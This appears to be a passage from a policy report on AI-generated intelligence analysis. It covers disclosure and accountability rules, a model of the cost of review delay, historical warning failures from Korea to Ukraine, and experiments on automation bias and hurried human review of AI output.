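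This approach also weakens an advantage of coordination that Smith defended in 1957, when he argued that planners had to read each sentence in exactly the same way. Two officials who ask the same system slightly different questions may get different answers and enter a meeting with different ideas of what the agencies believe. Agencies could limit the problem by having the system quote the agreed judgments word for word and mark everything else as its own.

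The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, written by practitioners who have built an intelligence team around AI from the start, proposes that the finished paper no longer be the main product. Analysts would record each judgment as structured data when they made it, including how reliable a source is, how much weight it deserves and what it implies for a forecast. The data would also show which system action brought up each item and which analyst accepted or challenged it. Models would update the forecasts as information arrived, and readers could query the result at any time.

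The scheme keeps old judgments unchanged so that the team can score them once the outcome is known. Canadian analysts were already putting numerical probabilities on their forecasts in 2005, and Mandel and Barnes scored more than 1,500 of them, so the paper overstates its case in saying that the scheme makes accuracy measurable for the first time in history. AI adds the capacity to record far more of the steps that led to each forecast. The paper acknowledges that the scheme does not yet have a long track record.

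They also insist that people should make the judgments. A model can give fluent reasons for a conclusion, but those reasons may not be why it reached that conclusion. Analysts' accounts of their reasoning are not perfectly reliable either, but other people can question analysts and hold them to their answers.

The more cautious *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform*, in The Cipher Brief, argues that the intelligence agencies should offer rigour while others optimise for speed, scale and profit. Even the article that would embed analysis in decisions expects trusted human judgment to become more valuable as information moves faster. By contrast, Schlickenmaier, a former senior analyst, warns in *Software-Defined Intelligence*, published in CIA's journal, that without change the agencies may become obsolete before they know it. Agencies could reconcile these positions by sending detections at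 once and taking longer over the few assessments on which a large decision depends.

### The rules, and whether they are in force

The clearest rule on AI-only reports lasted about twenty months. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* alongside a presidential memorandum, NSM-25. Its list of prohibited AI uses barred agencies from issuing reports or analysis based solely on AI output unless a sufficient warning let readers recognise this. NGA's label, which came eight months later, met that condition.

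On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026), which replaces NSM-25 and rescinds both it and "associated guidance". NSPM-11 does not name the framework, but the framework was the main guidance that accompanied NSM-25, so the disclosure rule was almost certainly rescinded too. NSPM-11 has no labelling rule of its own.

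The memorandum ordered a new policy on AI in national security systems and a classified annex, both due within 90 days, by 3 September. Agency heads must then rewrite their policies to match. It is uncertain whether the new policy restores the warning. Until a rule requires labels such as NGA's, their use depends on each agency's practice.

Views of the change differ. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called NSM-25 outdated and a burden on AI adoption. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the new text tells agencies little about how to protect people's rights, whereas the framework had set out concrete steps. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, where the former officials Nguyen and Horowitz give separate views, Horowitz sees more continuity than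 change, though he doubts that everyone will trust this White House to carry out the policy. EPIC's point about concrete steps is the stronger one for AI-written intelligence, because readers can't tell from a general commitment to reliable AI which paper a machine wrote.

The tradecraft standards in ICD 203 do not mention who or what must write a paper, so on a natural reading they cover a machine's draft too. An agency that relied on a model would have to describe how good that method is, state its uncertainty and separate reported facts from judgments. Ellis listed the practical questions that remain open:

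- how to source and validate AI-assisted analysis;
- how much confidence to attach to machine-generated insights;
- how to separate AI synthesis from human judgment;
- what standards should govern AI content in finished intelligence.

His list suggests that the existing standards apply in principle but that analysts do not yet have an agreed way to follow them.

### Who answers for a product that nobody wrote

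With an ordinary paper, a reader can call the analyst, whose supervisors have also vouched for its quality. A National Intelligence Estimate has the backing of the Director of National Intelligence and names the agencies that disagreed. A machine-generated product has an issuing agency, whose head is the obvious person to hold responsible.

NSPM-11 supports this only in part. It makes commanders, directors and agency heads "responsible and accountable", but the passage refers to their obligations on free speech, ideological bias, surveillance, civil liberties and privacy. It does not assign responsibility for an AI-written assessment that is wrong but respects everyone's rights. Horowitz reads the memorandum's emphasis on the chain of command more broadly, as making commanders responsible for using AI appropriately. Insurance Journal noted that the guidelines did not directly specify how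 much human involvement AI use requires.

An agency head can accept blame for a bad warning but cannot explain how the system reached it, and an official with ten minutes to act needs that explanation. Whitworth said that the label lets commanders and the president assess a product and perhaps ask more questions. An imagery analyst can answer questions about a detection by looking at the picture, but with an assessment there may be nobody to ask who has thought about the question.

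Lakshmi Raman, the CIA's chief AI officer, raised the same issue in GovCIO's *CIA's Future Relies on Human-AI Collaboration, CAIO Says*. She asked who takes on the risk and makes the decisions once AI has sped up the processing. One workable answer is the official who approved the system for that use. Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, says the new standard requires agencies to test a system before deployment, monitor it while it runs and be able to shut it off when it goes wrong. NSPM-11 also ordered common testing methods, with a draft due by early October 2026.

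An official who approves a system in advance could answer for how often it mistakes a truck for a missile launcher, because testers can count those errors in thousands of images. Testers have no comparable set of cases for judgments about a foreign leader's intentions, so a reader learns much less about them from advance approval. The agency still needs a named analyst for these judgments who has read the evidence, adopted the draft as their own and can defend it to other agencies.

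## How much does delay cost, and is review really the bottleneck?

The case for faster review depends on two assumptions, that delay is harmful and that officials would act sooner without it. The harm depends mainly on how long officials have to decide. The second assumption fits the historical record poorly. Before several famous surprise attacks, leaders received a warning and did not act on it, or the agencies finished their review in time and reached the wrong conclusion.

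### Decision windows by threat

A missile takes about half an hour to arrive from Russia. A president would have less than ten minutes of that time to absorb the information, review the options and decide, according to estimates cited by the Congressional Research Service. Agencies cannot coordinate a text in that time. This time pressure is not new. The National Security Archive has published a 1968 Strategic Air Command history that favoured a "fire on warning" doctrine. The Archive also describes a 1975 report by RAND, a research organisation, which estimated that US Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's order.

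Policy sets part of this limit, because the US wants to be able to launch its weapons before attacking warheads land. The Congressional Research Service (2021) summarises critics' argument that a president who could not launch so quickly would have time to wait for better information. Removing the option to launch that quickly would give the people who assess a warning far more time than any faster procedure could. A study that Congress required from the Institute for Defense Analyses described a common fear that the current process makes an adequately informed decision difficult.

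Network intrusions leave defenders minutes to respond, and that time is shrinking. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) measures "breakout time", the interval between an intruder's first access and first move to another machine. In criminal intrusions it averaged 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest took 27 seconds. According to the company's summary (CrowdStrike, 2026), intruders moved 65 percent faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. In one case the intruder began stealing data within four minutes (Salivio, 2026).

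CrowdStrike sells protection against intrusions. Its averages cover criminals, so they may not describe foreign intelligence services, which often prefer to stay hidden. Defenders can still limit the damage after breakout, and a warning to other organisations that the same intruder might attack next could remain useful for days. Agencies have more reason to coordinate such a warning than an alarm about a single machine.

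Invasions give the most notice. Cynthia Grabo, who wrote and researched for the US agencies' joint Watch Committee from 1950 to 1975, explained why in *Strategic Warning*, an article for the CIA's journal. An army begins its large movements of troops and supplies weeks or months ahead and can almost never hide them entirely. The last preparations, such as staff conferences and final orders, are easy to hide. Evidence may therefore become scarcer just before an attack, and an analyst who waits for proof may see less enemy activity instead.

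Attack dates are also unreliable. Grabo cited a study of 162 planned attacks, of which about 44 percent were late, 5 percent early and 51 percent on time. Hitler is said to have postponed his 1940 offensive in the west 29 times. Colonel Hans Oster, a Dutch source in German counter-intelligence, told the Dutch nearly every date, including the right one. By then they had stopped believing the warnings. Grabo concluded that analysts should concentrate on whether an enemy is preparing to attack and put much less trust in forecasts of when.

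Several governments believe that their notice of a major war is getting shorter. The Forge, an Australian defence website, quotes the Australian government's warning that the country no longer has "a ten-year window of strategic warning time" and reports similar concerns in Britain and the United States. These long-term planning judgments do not measure how long a build-up stays visible. The Modern War Institute's *Surprise, Surprise* notes that the Hamas attacks surprised Israel in October 2023 and that Israel's strikes surprised Iran in June 2025, but attributes such surprises partly to misperception.

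| Threat | Decision window | Evidence that it is shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| Missile attack | Under ten minutes for the president, out of a flight of about thirty | Little; planners already counted in minutes by the 1970s |
| Network intrusion | Seconds to hours | Average breakout time fell from about 48 to 29 minutes in a year, on one company's figures |
| Invasion | Weeks to months after the build-up becomes visible | Government statements, but no measured trend |

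### A model of the cost of delay

In a simple model of when review is worth the delay, officials can act on a warning at once or have it reviewed first.

- p is the probability that the warning is true.
- L is the loss if the threat is real and nobody acts.
- s0 is the share of that loss that officials avert by acting at once, and s1 the share they avert by acting after review.
- F is the cost of acting on a false warning.
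- r is the share of false warnings that reviewers stop, and m the share of true warnings that they wrongly stop.

Acting at once has an expected value of p L s0 − (1 − p) F. Acting only on warnings that pass review has an expected value of p L (1 − m) s1 − (1 − p)(1 − r) F. Review therefore pays when

(1 − p) r F > p L (s0 − (1 − m) s1)

The left side is the loss avoided when reviewers stop false alarms, and the right side is the extra loss when officials act late or reviewers reject a true warning.

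Suppose p = 0.2, L = 100, F = 10, r = 0.8, m = 0.05 and s0 = 0.9, and that s1 is 0.88 after two hours of review and 0.5 after two days. These numbers are invented and do not describe a real threat.

| Choice | Expected loss averted | Expected cost of false alarms | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 18.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Act after two hours of review | 16.7 | 1.6 | 15.1 |
| Act after two days of review | 9.5 | 1.6 | 7.9 |

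A two-hour review and a two-day review each avoid 6.4 in losses from false alarms. The two-hour review adds only 1.28 in other losses, but the two-day review adds 8.5. If the avertable share falls steadily between two hours and two days, review does more harm than good after about 35 hours. Even a perfect two-day review, one that stopped every false warning and no true one, would only break even.

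Cutting the review from two days to two hours adds 7.2 to the net value, and making it instant adds only 0.4 more. An agency whose reviews take days has much to gain from speed, while one that already answers within hours should probably work on catching more errors.

The result also depends on p, how plausible the warning looks at the start. With the other numbers unchanged, two hours of review is worthwhile whenever p is below about 0.56, but two days is worthwhile only when p is below about 0.16. Agencies should therefore spend the most time reviewing the warnings they doubt most, although someone has to make a quick first guess at p.

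The model counts the harm from each false alarm separately, but in practice false alarms also weaken later warnings. Grabo recalled that for at least a year before North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, US agencies received about one report a month that gave a date for the attack. They gave the June report no more weight than the others. In October 1969 the Watch Committee began to forecast in its weekly report that North Vietnam would launch an offensive in Laos. After eight weeks the committee dropped the forecast, which it still believed, because readers had started to question it. It renewed the forecast in January, and the offensive came in mid-February.

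### Warn now and review afterwards

Officials can also take a first step immediately, then review the warning and reverse the step if they judge it false. Let c be the share of F that they cannot recover, and assume that reversing the step when the warning is true loses all the protection. With the same numbers, the net value is 15.5 − 6.4c.

Acting first is always better than waiting for the two-day review, even if nothing is recoverable. It is better than waiting for the two-hour review only if c is below about 0.06. So if reviewers can answer within hours, officials should usually wait unless the first step can be reversed with almost no loss. If c is above about 0.86, reviewing after acting does more harm than good, because it recovers almost nothing from false alarms and sometimes cancels a justified response.

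Some first steps are much easier to reverse than others. A company can disconnect a suspicious computer and reconnect it an hour later. A government that calls up reservists can send them home, but it cannot recover the lost working days. The warning itself may be hard to withdraw, as the leak of the first report on damage to Iran's nuclear sites showed.

In *Anticipating Surprise*, her textbook for analysts, Grabo (2002) thought policymakers would be most open to early, uncertain warnings when they could take a small first step, such as a diplomatic approach, and would resist if they had to move troops. For example, in April 2021, Russian troops were gathering near Ukraine, and US intelligence suggested that President Putin might use a speech to justify military action. President Biden telephoned him, raised the build-up and proposed a summit. The speech was milder than expected, and Russia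 announced the end of its exercises a day later. The call was a small step, so Biden did not need to know first whether the intelligence was right.

### Betts and Grabo on why warnings fail

In *Surprise Attack* (1982), the political scientist Richard Betts studied cases including Pearl Harbor, the Korean War and three Arab-Israeli conflicts. He argued that intelligence services usually do warn of surprise attacks, and that the attacks succeed because political leaders do not believe the warnings. If he is right, faster review would mostly get warnings sooner to leaders who still would not act on them.

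Chinese troops entered the Korean War in October 1950, as United Nations forces advanced through North Korea. On 15 November the agencies' warning committee gave what Grabo considered a substantial warning of a major Chinese intervention, though it could have been clearer. When the main Chinese offensive came on 26 November, nobody had halted the advance or prepared defences, so in her view the warning had failed whatever its quality.

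But Grabo placed more of the blame on the agencies. Analysts often told each other plainly what they feared, then wrote something weaker. She thought the main reason was fear of being wrong, since an analyst who predicts an attack that never comes looks worse than one who misses an attack for lack of proof. Before the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968, the agencies reported that Soviet forces could invade but put off judging whether they would, apparently hoping for clearer evidence. When Grabo later asked a senior intelligence officer why they had not called an invasion probable, he said they had been afraid of being wrong.

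The wish for agreement weakened the wording further, producing vague compromises of the kind Kent had blamed on haste, such as "It is possible that the adversary is considering an attack". Dissents did not solve the problem, because a footnote records only the position of an agency as a whole, and in Grabo's experience the people who judged a crisis correctly were usually a minority inside every agency.

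Coordination can therefore delay a warning even when it takes little time. If a committee meets for an hour and agrees on a vague sentence, readers won't understand the warning until events make its meaning clear. Grabo also rejected the idea that faster collection and reporting would ensure better warning, because the important evidence was often weeks old and someone still had to put it together.

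Both writers worked mainly from attacks that came as a surprise, which limits what readers can conclude from their cases. Grabo acknowledged that an early warning may lead a government to deter an attack, after which nobody can show there was ever a threat. Historians cannot count those successes, so they cannot calculate how often leaders ignore a good warning. Cases of armies massing at a border are also a poor guide to intrusions that spread in half an hour.

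Other studies agree that the trouble can start at several points. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* describes a process in which collectors must notice an enemy's action, analysts must interpret it, and people in many roles handle the information before it reaches anyone who can decide. Sometimes only the last step fails. The Cipher Brief's *Strategic Warning Intelligence* discusses an accurate US warning of October 1990 that Yugoslavia was about to break up, which senior officials ignored because it was unwelcome.

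### The Yom Kippur War, 1973

Egypt and Syria surprised both Israel and the United States when they attacked Israel at about 2 p.m. on Yom Kippur, 6 October 1973. That December, a review by several US agencies described the evidence available before the attack as "plentiful" and "ominous" (quoted in CIA 2012). The review judged that the agencies' conclusions had been "quite simply, obviously, and starkly" wrong, as Penney reports in *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War*.

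On 4 October 1973, a junior analyst at the National Security Agency briefed the CIA, which was sceptical of her conclusions. That afternoon, less than two days before the attack, the agencies stated in their joint Watch Report that they did not expect war, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *NSA Review Of Intelligence Failures In The Yom Kippur War*. The agencies had met their deadline, and a review that took minutes would have produced the same wrong answer a little earlier.

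CIA analysts wrongly assumed that the Arab states' military weakness would keep them from attacking. The CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* notes that the analysts did not explore whether leaders might go to war for political ends even at the risk of losing. Several agencies shared this assumption, so coordination did not expose it. The reviewers needed someone assigned to argue that Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had reasons to fight a war he could not win.

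Israel had too little review of its intelligence before the October 1973 war. According to the official inquiry's partial report, published in English in *Israel* (1974), military intelligence dominated national assessments, and the army's high command and the political leaders only began to expect full-scale war early on the morning of the attack. Brookings' *Enigma* describes King Hussein of Jordan's secret visit to a government guesthouse near Tel Aviv on 25 September, eleven days before the attack, which historians generally count as a warning.

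Yigael Yadin, a member of the inquiry, wanted the head of military intelligence to remain first among equals but to face second opinions. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War* reports that he proposed research staffs for the Foreign Ministry and the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. A similar recommendation a decade earlier had led to nothing. The American case suggests that his reform would have helped only if the new staffs had been willing to start from different assumptions. In the last days before the war, the Israelis began to waver and asked the Americans for guidance, but received none.

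### Ukraine, 2021 to 2022

The Guardian's *A war foretold* (2026), reprinted in Taipei Times as *The Phone Call* (2026), is the fullest public account of the warnings before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and draws on more than 100 interviews. Russian forces began a second build-up on Ukraine's borders in September 2021, and within a month it was hard to ignore. The CIA and Britain's MI6 sent memos to Kyiv at the end of October, nearly four months before the invasion began on 24 February 2022. Two more days of review before the first memo would have shortened that warning time by less than two percent.

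Review moved quickly in any case. Biden ordered officials to share as much as possible with allies and to make some of the intelligence public. Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, described a system that let officials from different agencies comment before anything was released, to make sure it didn't reveal a source. One European official recalled receiving classified briefings from the Americans and reading the same information in the New York Times a few hours later. The reviewers only had to protect sources and did not have to agree again on whether Russia would invade.

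The disbelief came from NATO allies. In mid-November Haines told their intelligence chiefs that there was a real chance of a massive invasion, and most were sceptical. French and German officials had much the same information about the troops but judged Putin's intentions differently. A British defence intelligence official said that the Europeans began by asking why he would invade, while the British asked why he wouldn't.

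Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, feared that talk of war would cause panic and wreck the economy, and suspected that this was Putin's plan. On 22 February, two days before the invasion, his security council rejected martial law and chose a weaker state of emergency. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, who commanded the army, later said that martial law should have come in January or February so that he could move troops. A general in Ukraine's military intelligence agency disagreed, believing that open preparation would have driven millions to flee and might have lost the country. The model counts the cost of acting only when a warning is false, so it leaves out the harm Zelensky feared even if the warning was true.

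Some officials took small steps without him. From January, military intelligence officers rented safe houses around Kyiv under cover of a month-long training exercise, then extended the exercise when no attack came. On the last evening before the invasion, generals moved some units and laid mines in the Black Sea without permission. One general said they could have faced court cases if Russia had not invaded.

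The last days do not fit Grabo's rule that evidence thins out before an attack. Poland had doubted the warnings but changed its view in the final two weeks, partly because of new intelligence on Russian troops in Belarus. On 23 February its ambassador in Kyiv received a telegram saying the invasion would start that night. Germany's foreign intelligence chief, Bruno Kahl, still flew to Kyiv that evening for meetings the next day, and Polish officers had to help get him out.

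The successful warning also contained a large mistake. Washington and London expected Russia to take Kyiv quickly, partly because they relied too much on Russia's own estimates of its forces. Oleksiy Reznikov, Ukraine's defence minister, thought this was why the Pentagon refused his request in November for more and better weapons. He compared himself to a neighbour with three days to live, to whom nobody gives expensive medicine. Many Europeans had doubted the invasion because they thought the Russian force too small to hold the country, and they were right that it was too small. A joint review that assessed Putin's plan and its chances of success separately might have combined the American judgment of the plan with the European judgment of its chances.

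Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argues against sorting warnings into successes and failures. The Ukrainian case supports her argument, since the Americans correctly predicted the attack but misjudged its result, and could not persuade several of the governments that most needed to listen.

### When a faster review helps

The model can account for leaders' disbelief by multiplying each net value by b, the probability that they act on a warning. If b is 0.25, cutting review from two days to two hours raises the value from 2.0 to 3.8. Keeping the two-day review but doubling b to 0.5 raises it to 4.0. When leaders are this doubtful, doubling the probability that they act is worth about as much as removing nearly all the delay.

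Review may affect whether leaders believe the warning. With the same invented numbers, a two-day review that was too slow before becomes worthwhile if it makes leaders about 27 percent more likely to act, for example by raising b from 0.40 to just over 0.50. Agencies that skip coordination to save time should ask whether the recipient will trust one agency's word.

Faster review helps most when review takes up much of the time available to act and the recipient is ready to act. A warning of a terrorist attack planned for next week may meet both conditions, as may a warning to companies that an intruder is moving from one victim to the next. The other agencies must also have something to add, such as a source the drafter has not seen. In these cases, AI that drafts or compares texts in seconds could save useful time.

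Faster review would have made little difference before the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, when the reviewers shared a false assumption, or before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, when the warning went out months ahead. No committee can review an alarm in time to stop an intruder who spreads through a computer network in 27 seconds, so agencies have to decide beforehand which automatic responses they will allow.

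The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* proposes making it less politically damaging to act on a warning that does not come true, which would mean senior leaders defending subordinates who took sensible precautions. This would change the incentive that Grabo described, but the article describes it as the hardest of its three proposals because it requires a change of culture.

Rebuilding trust takes longer than reviewing a draft. Before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, a European foreign minister reminded the US secretary of state of the 2003 case for war with Iraq and said he had been "one of those who believed you". John Foreman, then Britain's defence attaché in Moscow, also blamed Iraq for the reluctance he met.

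## How well do people check AI output when they are short of time?

A reviewer with ten minutes to approve an AI draft can check the spelling of names, the format and whether the cited reports exist, but rarely has time to notice that the draft leaves out an important report or to work out another explanation for the evidence. The draft gives no sign of either, so the reviewer has to think of them unaided. Officials who reviewed the Russia assessment in a hurry in 2016 also kept mostly to its wording and sourcing.

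When nothing looks wrong, approving is easiest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated material with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when correcting took extra effort and when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. An approval form creates the same imbalance if reviewers can accept with one click but must write a reason to object.

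### Automation bias and reasonable trust

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when an analyst never looks for an intercept that the software ranked too low. In a commission error, the person accepts wrong output, such as a mistaken judgment in an AI draft.

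Trust in an accurate system is not a bias, and someone who rechecked every sum on a calculator would be wasting time. Suppose that a draft is wrong with probability e, that a check takes t minutes and catches a share d of the wrong drafts, and that a mistake costs C minutes of later work if it gets through. Checking pays when

e d C > t

A reviewer who follows this rule can still go badly wrong by underestimating how often drafts contain errors. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model checked briefs for a client, so the result illustrates the rule but does not measure human behaviour. The drafts were wrong in 30 percent of cases, and the model's instructions counted each error that reached the client as 600 minutes of later work. When the model knew the true error rate, it looked something up in all 40 reviews and no wrong figure reached the client. When the experimenter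 told it that the drafter was wrong only 3 percent of the time, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5 percent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. This saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but caused an average of 135 minutes of later work.

If 3 percent of drafts had been wrong, as the reviewer believed, most of the checking it skipped would have been a waste of time. If the same share of wrong drafts had got through, about 2 percent of briefs would have contained a mistake. Those mistakes would have lost an average of 13.5 minutes per brief, less than the 21 minutes saved by skipping checks. The problem was that the reviewer believed the wrong error rate, and people reviewing AI output are in the same position unless someone has measured how often the system is wrong.

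### Experiments against the clock

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues asked people recruited online to choose medicines for sick aliens by applying a list of rules. The fictional setting meant that nobody had useful prior knowledge. An AI adviser recommended the best medicine in 60 percent of cases, an acceptable but inferior one in 20 percent and a wrong one in 20 percent. Participants scored one point for the best medicine and half a point for the inferior one. The researchers defined over-reliance as the share of the AI's inferior or wrong answers that a participant copied.

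In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Half saw timers, including one with a recommended limit of 60 seconds per alien.

| | Average score, no timer | Average score, timer | Seconds per case, no timer | Seconds per case, timer | Over-reliance, no timer | Over-reliance, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 51% | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| AI's answer shown at once | 77% | 74% | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
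| Own answer first, then the AI's | 79% | 76% | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

The AI helped people more when they were short of time, raising the average score by 23 points with a timer and by 11 without one. But the hurried participants who saw its answer at once also copied far more of its poor answers, and their average score was only four points better than the AI would have achieved alone. An office that measured only speed and average accuracy would have missed the copying.

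When the AI chose an inferior medicine, a participant could quickly confirm that it was acceptable, but had to work through the other rules to find that there was a better one. A similar problem is common in intelligence drafts. A reviewer can confirm that every source supports a draft's explanation without discovering that another explanation fits the sources better.

Swaroop and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 159 people alternated between timed and untimed shifts. Over-reliance on the AI did not rise significantly in the timed shifts. However, people who had worked a timed shift stayed fast in later untimed ones, which made the two conditions harder to compare. This carryover also suggests that habits formed in a crisis may outlast it.

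Professionals in a more realistic task relied less on the AI, but time pressure still affected them. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, recruited 28 pathologists, trainees and other pathology staff. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then did so again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half of the images had a ten-second countdown. The AI was a real model that performed well on about half of the images and poorly on the rest.

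The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 percent, the level that one kind of genetic test requires. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI help, or about 7 percent, the participant had originally been right and then followed the AI to a wrong answer. The number was the same with and without the countdown, but time pressure made these mistakes larger. The estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 points without it.

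The 7 percent understates the risk from bad advice, because the 560 estimates include those for which the AI was right. But nobody repeated the task without AI, so some of the changes may have been ordinary inconsistency. The AI reduced the average error under the countdown from 15.3 to 12.2 points, but 29 answers moved to the right side of the 25 percent line and 38 moved to the wrong side. Whether it helped depends on whether a laboratory cares more about the average error or about which side of the line an answer falls on.

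A measure of how far each person moved towards the AI gives a further clue. If I is the person's own first estimate, A the AI's estimate and F the final answer, reliance is

|F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

Someone who first estimates 20 percent, sees 40 percent from the AI and settles on 30 has a reliance of 0.5. The pathology staff averaged 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, a longer analysis of the same experiment, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) noted that it is generally rational to give good independent advice about half the weight. The average therefore does not prove bias, and the harm came from following advice that happened to be bad. Staff with more experience, or more confidence in their unaided estimates, relied on the AI less.

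The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did much worse than the pathology staff. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were always right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 percent to 20 percent among the least experienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced. The radiologists saw each suggestion before they had formed a view, whereas the pathology staff had already judged each image once.

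### Experts and AI drafts since 2025

None of these experiments used intelligence analysts, and possibly no published experiment has. The closest recent evidence comes from medicine, where doctors now approve notes and letters drafted by language models.

In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a 2026 survey of British family doctors, 141 respondents used software that writes up their consultations. About 44 percent found errors in 10 to 30 percent of the notes. About 41 percent corrected nearly all of their notes, while 16 percent corrected one in ten or fewer. Doctors in the last group may have unusually good software or may be missing mistakes, and a survey can't establish which. About half of the users considered the errors minor or insignificant.

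Other doctors protect themselves by ignoring much of what the AI writes. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients, published between 2023 and 2025. In live pilots, doctors used few of the drafts, edited almost all of the ones they used before sending them, and did not consistently save time. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in working clinics, compared notes written by doctors with and without a chatbot's assessment. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, so the doctors were not copying the chatbot wholesale. The trial does not show what they would have done if the assessment had been wrong.

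Experts can also reject advice that would have helped them. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 doctors had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases. Those with access to a language model scored a median of 76 percent, against 74 percent for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Rejecting good advice does more harm as models improve, so an agency that trains reviewers only to be suspicious of AI may lose as much as it gains.

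People defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, according to the medical education review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. If the same holds for intelligence, reviewers would be more likely to accept an AI's assessment than its detection of an aircraft, although the assessment needs more checking.

### A minute to stop a missile

Crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system had the same job as a reviewer of machine output, but much less time. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to base, killing both of its crew. The radar display had shown the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the official inquiry, the Patriot crew had about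 one minute to decide whether to fire.

The crew checked by sending an electronic signal that prompts an aircraft to identify itself, but the Tornado's equipment had probably lost power and did not respond. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler identification signal. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could not see other units' wider picture of the airspace. The Patriot crew had almost no other information to check the computer's classification against, unlike the officers who dismissed NORAD's false alarms in 1979 and 1980, who could consult independent sensors.

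The inquiry found that the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Some of that trust dated from the 1991 Gulf War, after which the Army thought highly of the Patriot's automatic mode. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the system since the late 1970s, warned against relying on it in a 1992 paper. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley recalls that after the 2003 incidents a general asked how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

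The 2003 war also shows why a system that is almost always right can still produce unreliable alarms. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory panel to the Pentagon. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that US Patriot units fired at 11 targets and brought down friendly aircraft in two of those firings. That is about one mistake per 20,000 sorties, but 18 percent of the decisions to fire were wrong because there were so few real missiles. An AI that searches thousands of reports a day for signs of an attack would have the same problem. Its reviewers most need to know what share of its alarms are false, because that share can be large even when the system is right about nearly everything it examines.

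After the loss of the Tornado, commanders tried to force a second look by ordering the launchers onto standby, so that the system could identify a target but could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Later in the war, radar interference created a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready to prepare them, without intending to fire. The batteries below him were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, and its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. The officer either did not know how the two settings interacted or forgot in the moment.

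Hawley warned against blaming the operators too much, because they did what the Army had trained them to do. He concluded in his later essay that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. Requiring a person to approve each output therefore guarantees little unless that person has the skill, information and time to reject it.

### Two essays on analysts and speed

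Two essays published by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence in 2026 raise similar concerns about analysts. Both are arguments, and neither author measured what analysts do. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, published in June, Debora Pfaff of the National Intelligence University argues that AI now takes part in reasoning that analysts used to do themselves. Pfaff writes that it influences how they frame a question and which hypotheses they consider, so the analyst becomes an "arbiter of synthetic cognition". Pfaff expects that analysts with heavy workloads or little time may accept AI text uncritically, partly because it sounds authoritative.

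Pfaff's proposals include labeling the AI-generated parts of a paper, describing the prompts that produced them, using several models, and requiring dissent and devil's advocacy. A label can help a hurried reviewer, but a record of prompts adds to the reading. Devil's advocacy takes time and is easy to drop when a deadline approaches. The medical pilots suggest that some professionals will ignore or rewrite AI drafts instead of accepting them.

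Edmondson, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, is more concerned with gradual change in *Judgment Under Tempo*. He argues that digital platforms that reward speed and easily readable products make it harder over time for analysts to seek deeper understanding or withhold judgments they cannot support. He says this pressure rarely causes an immediate error. If he is right, an agency that only counts mistakes in finished papers will notice the problem late.

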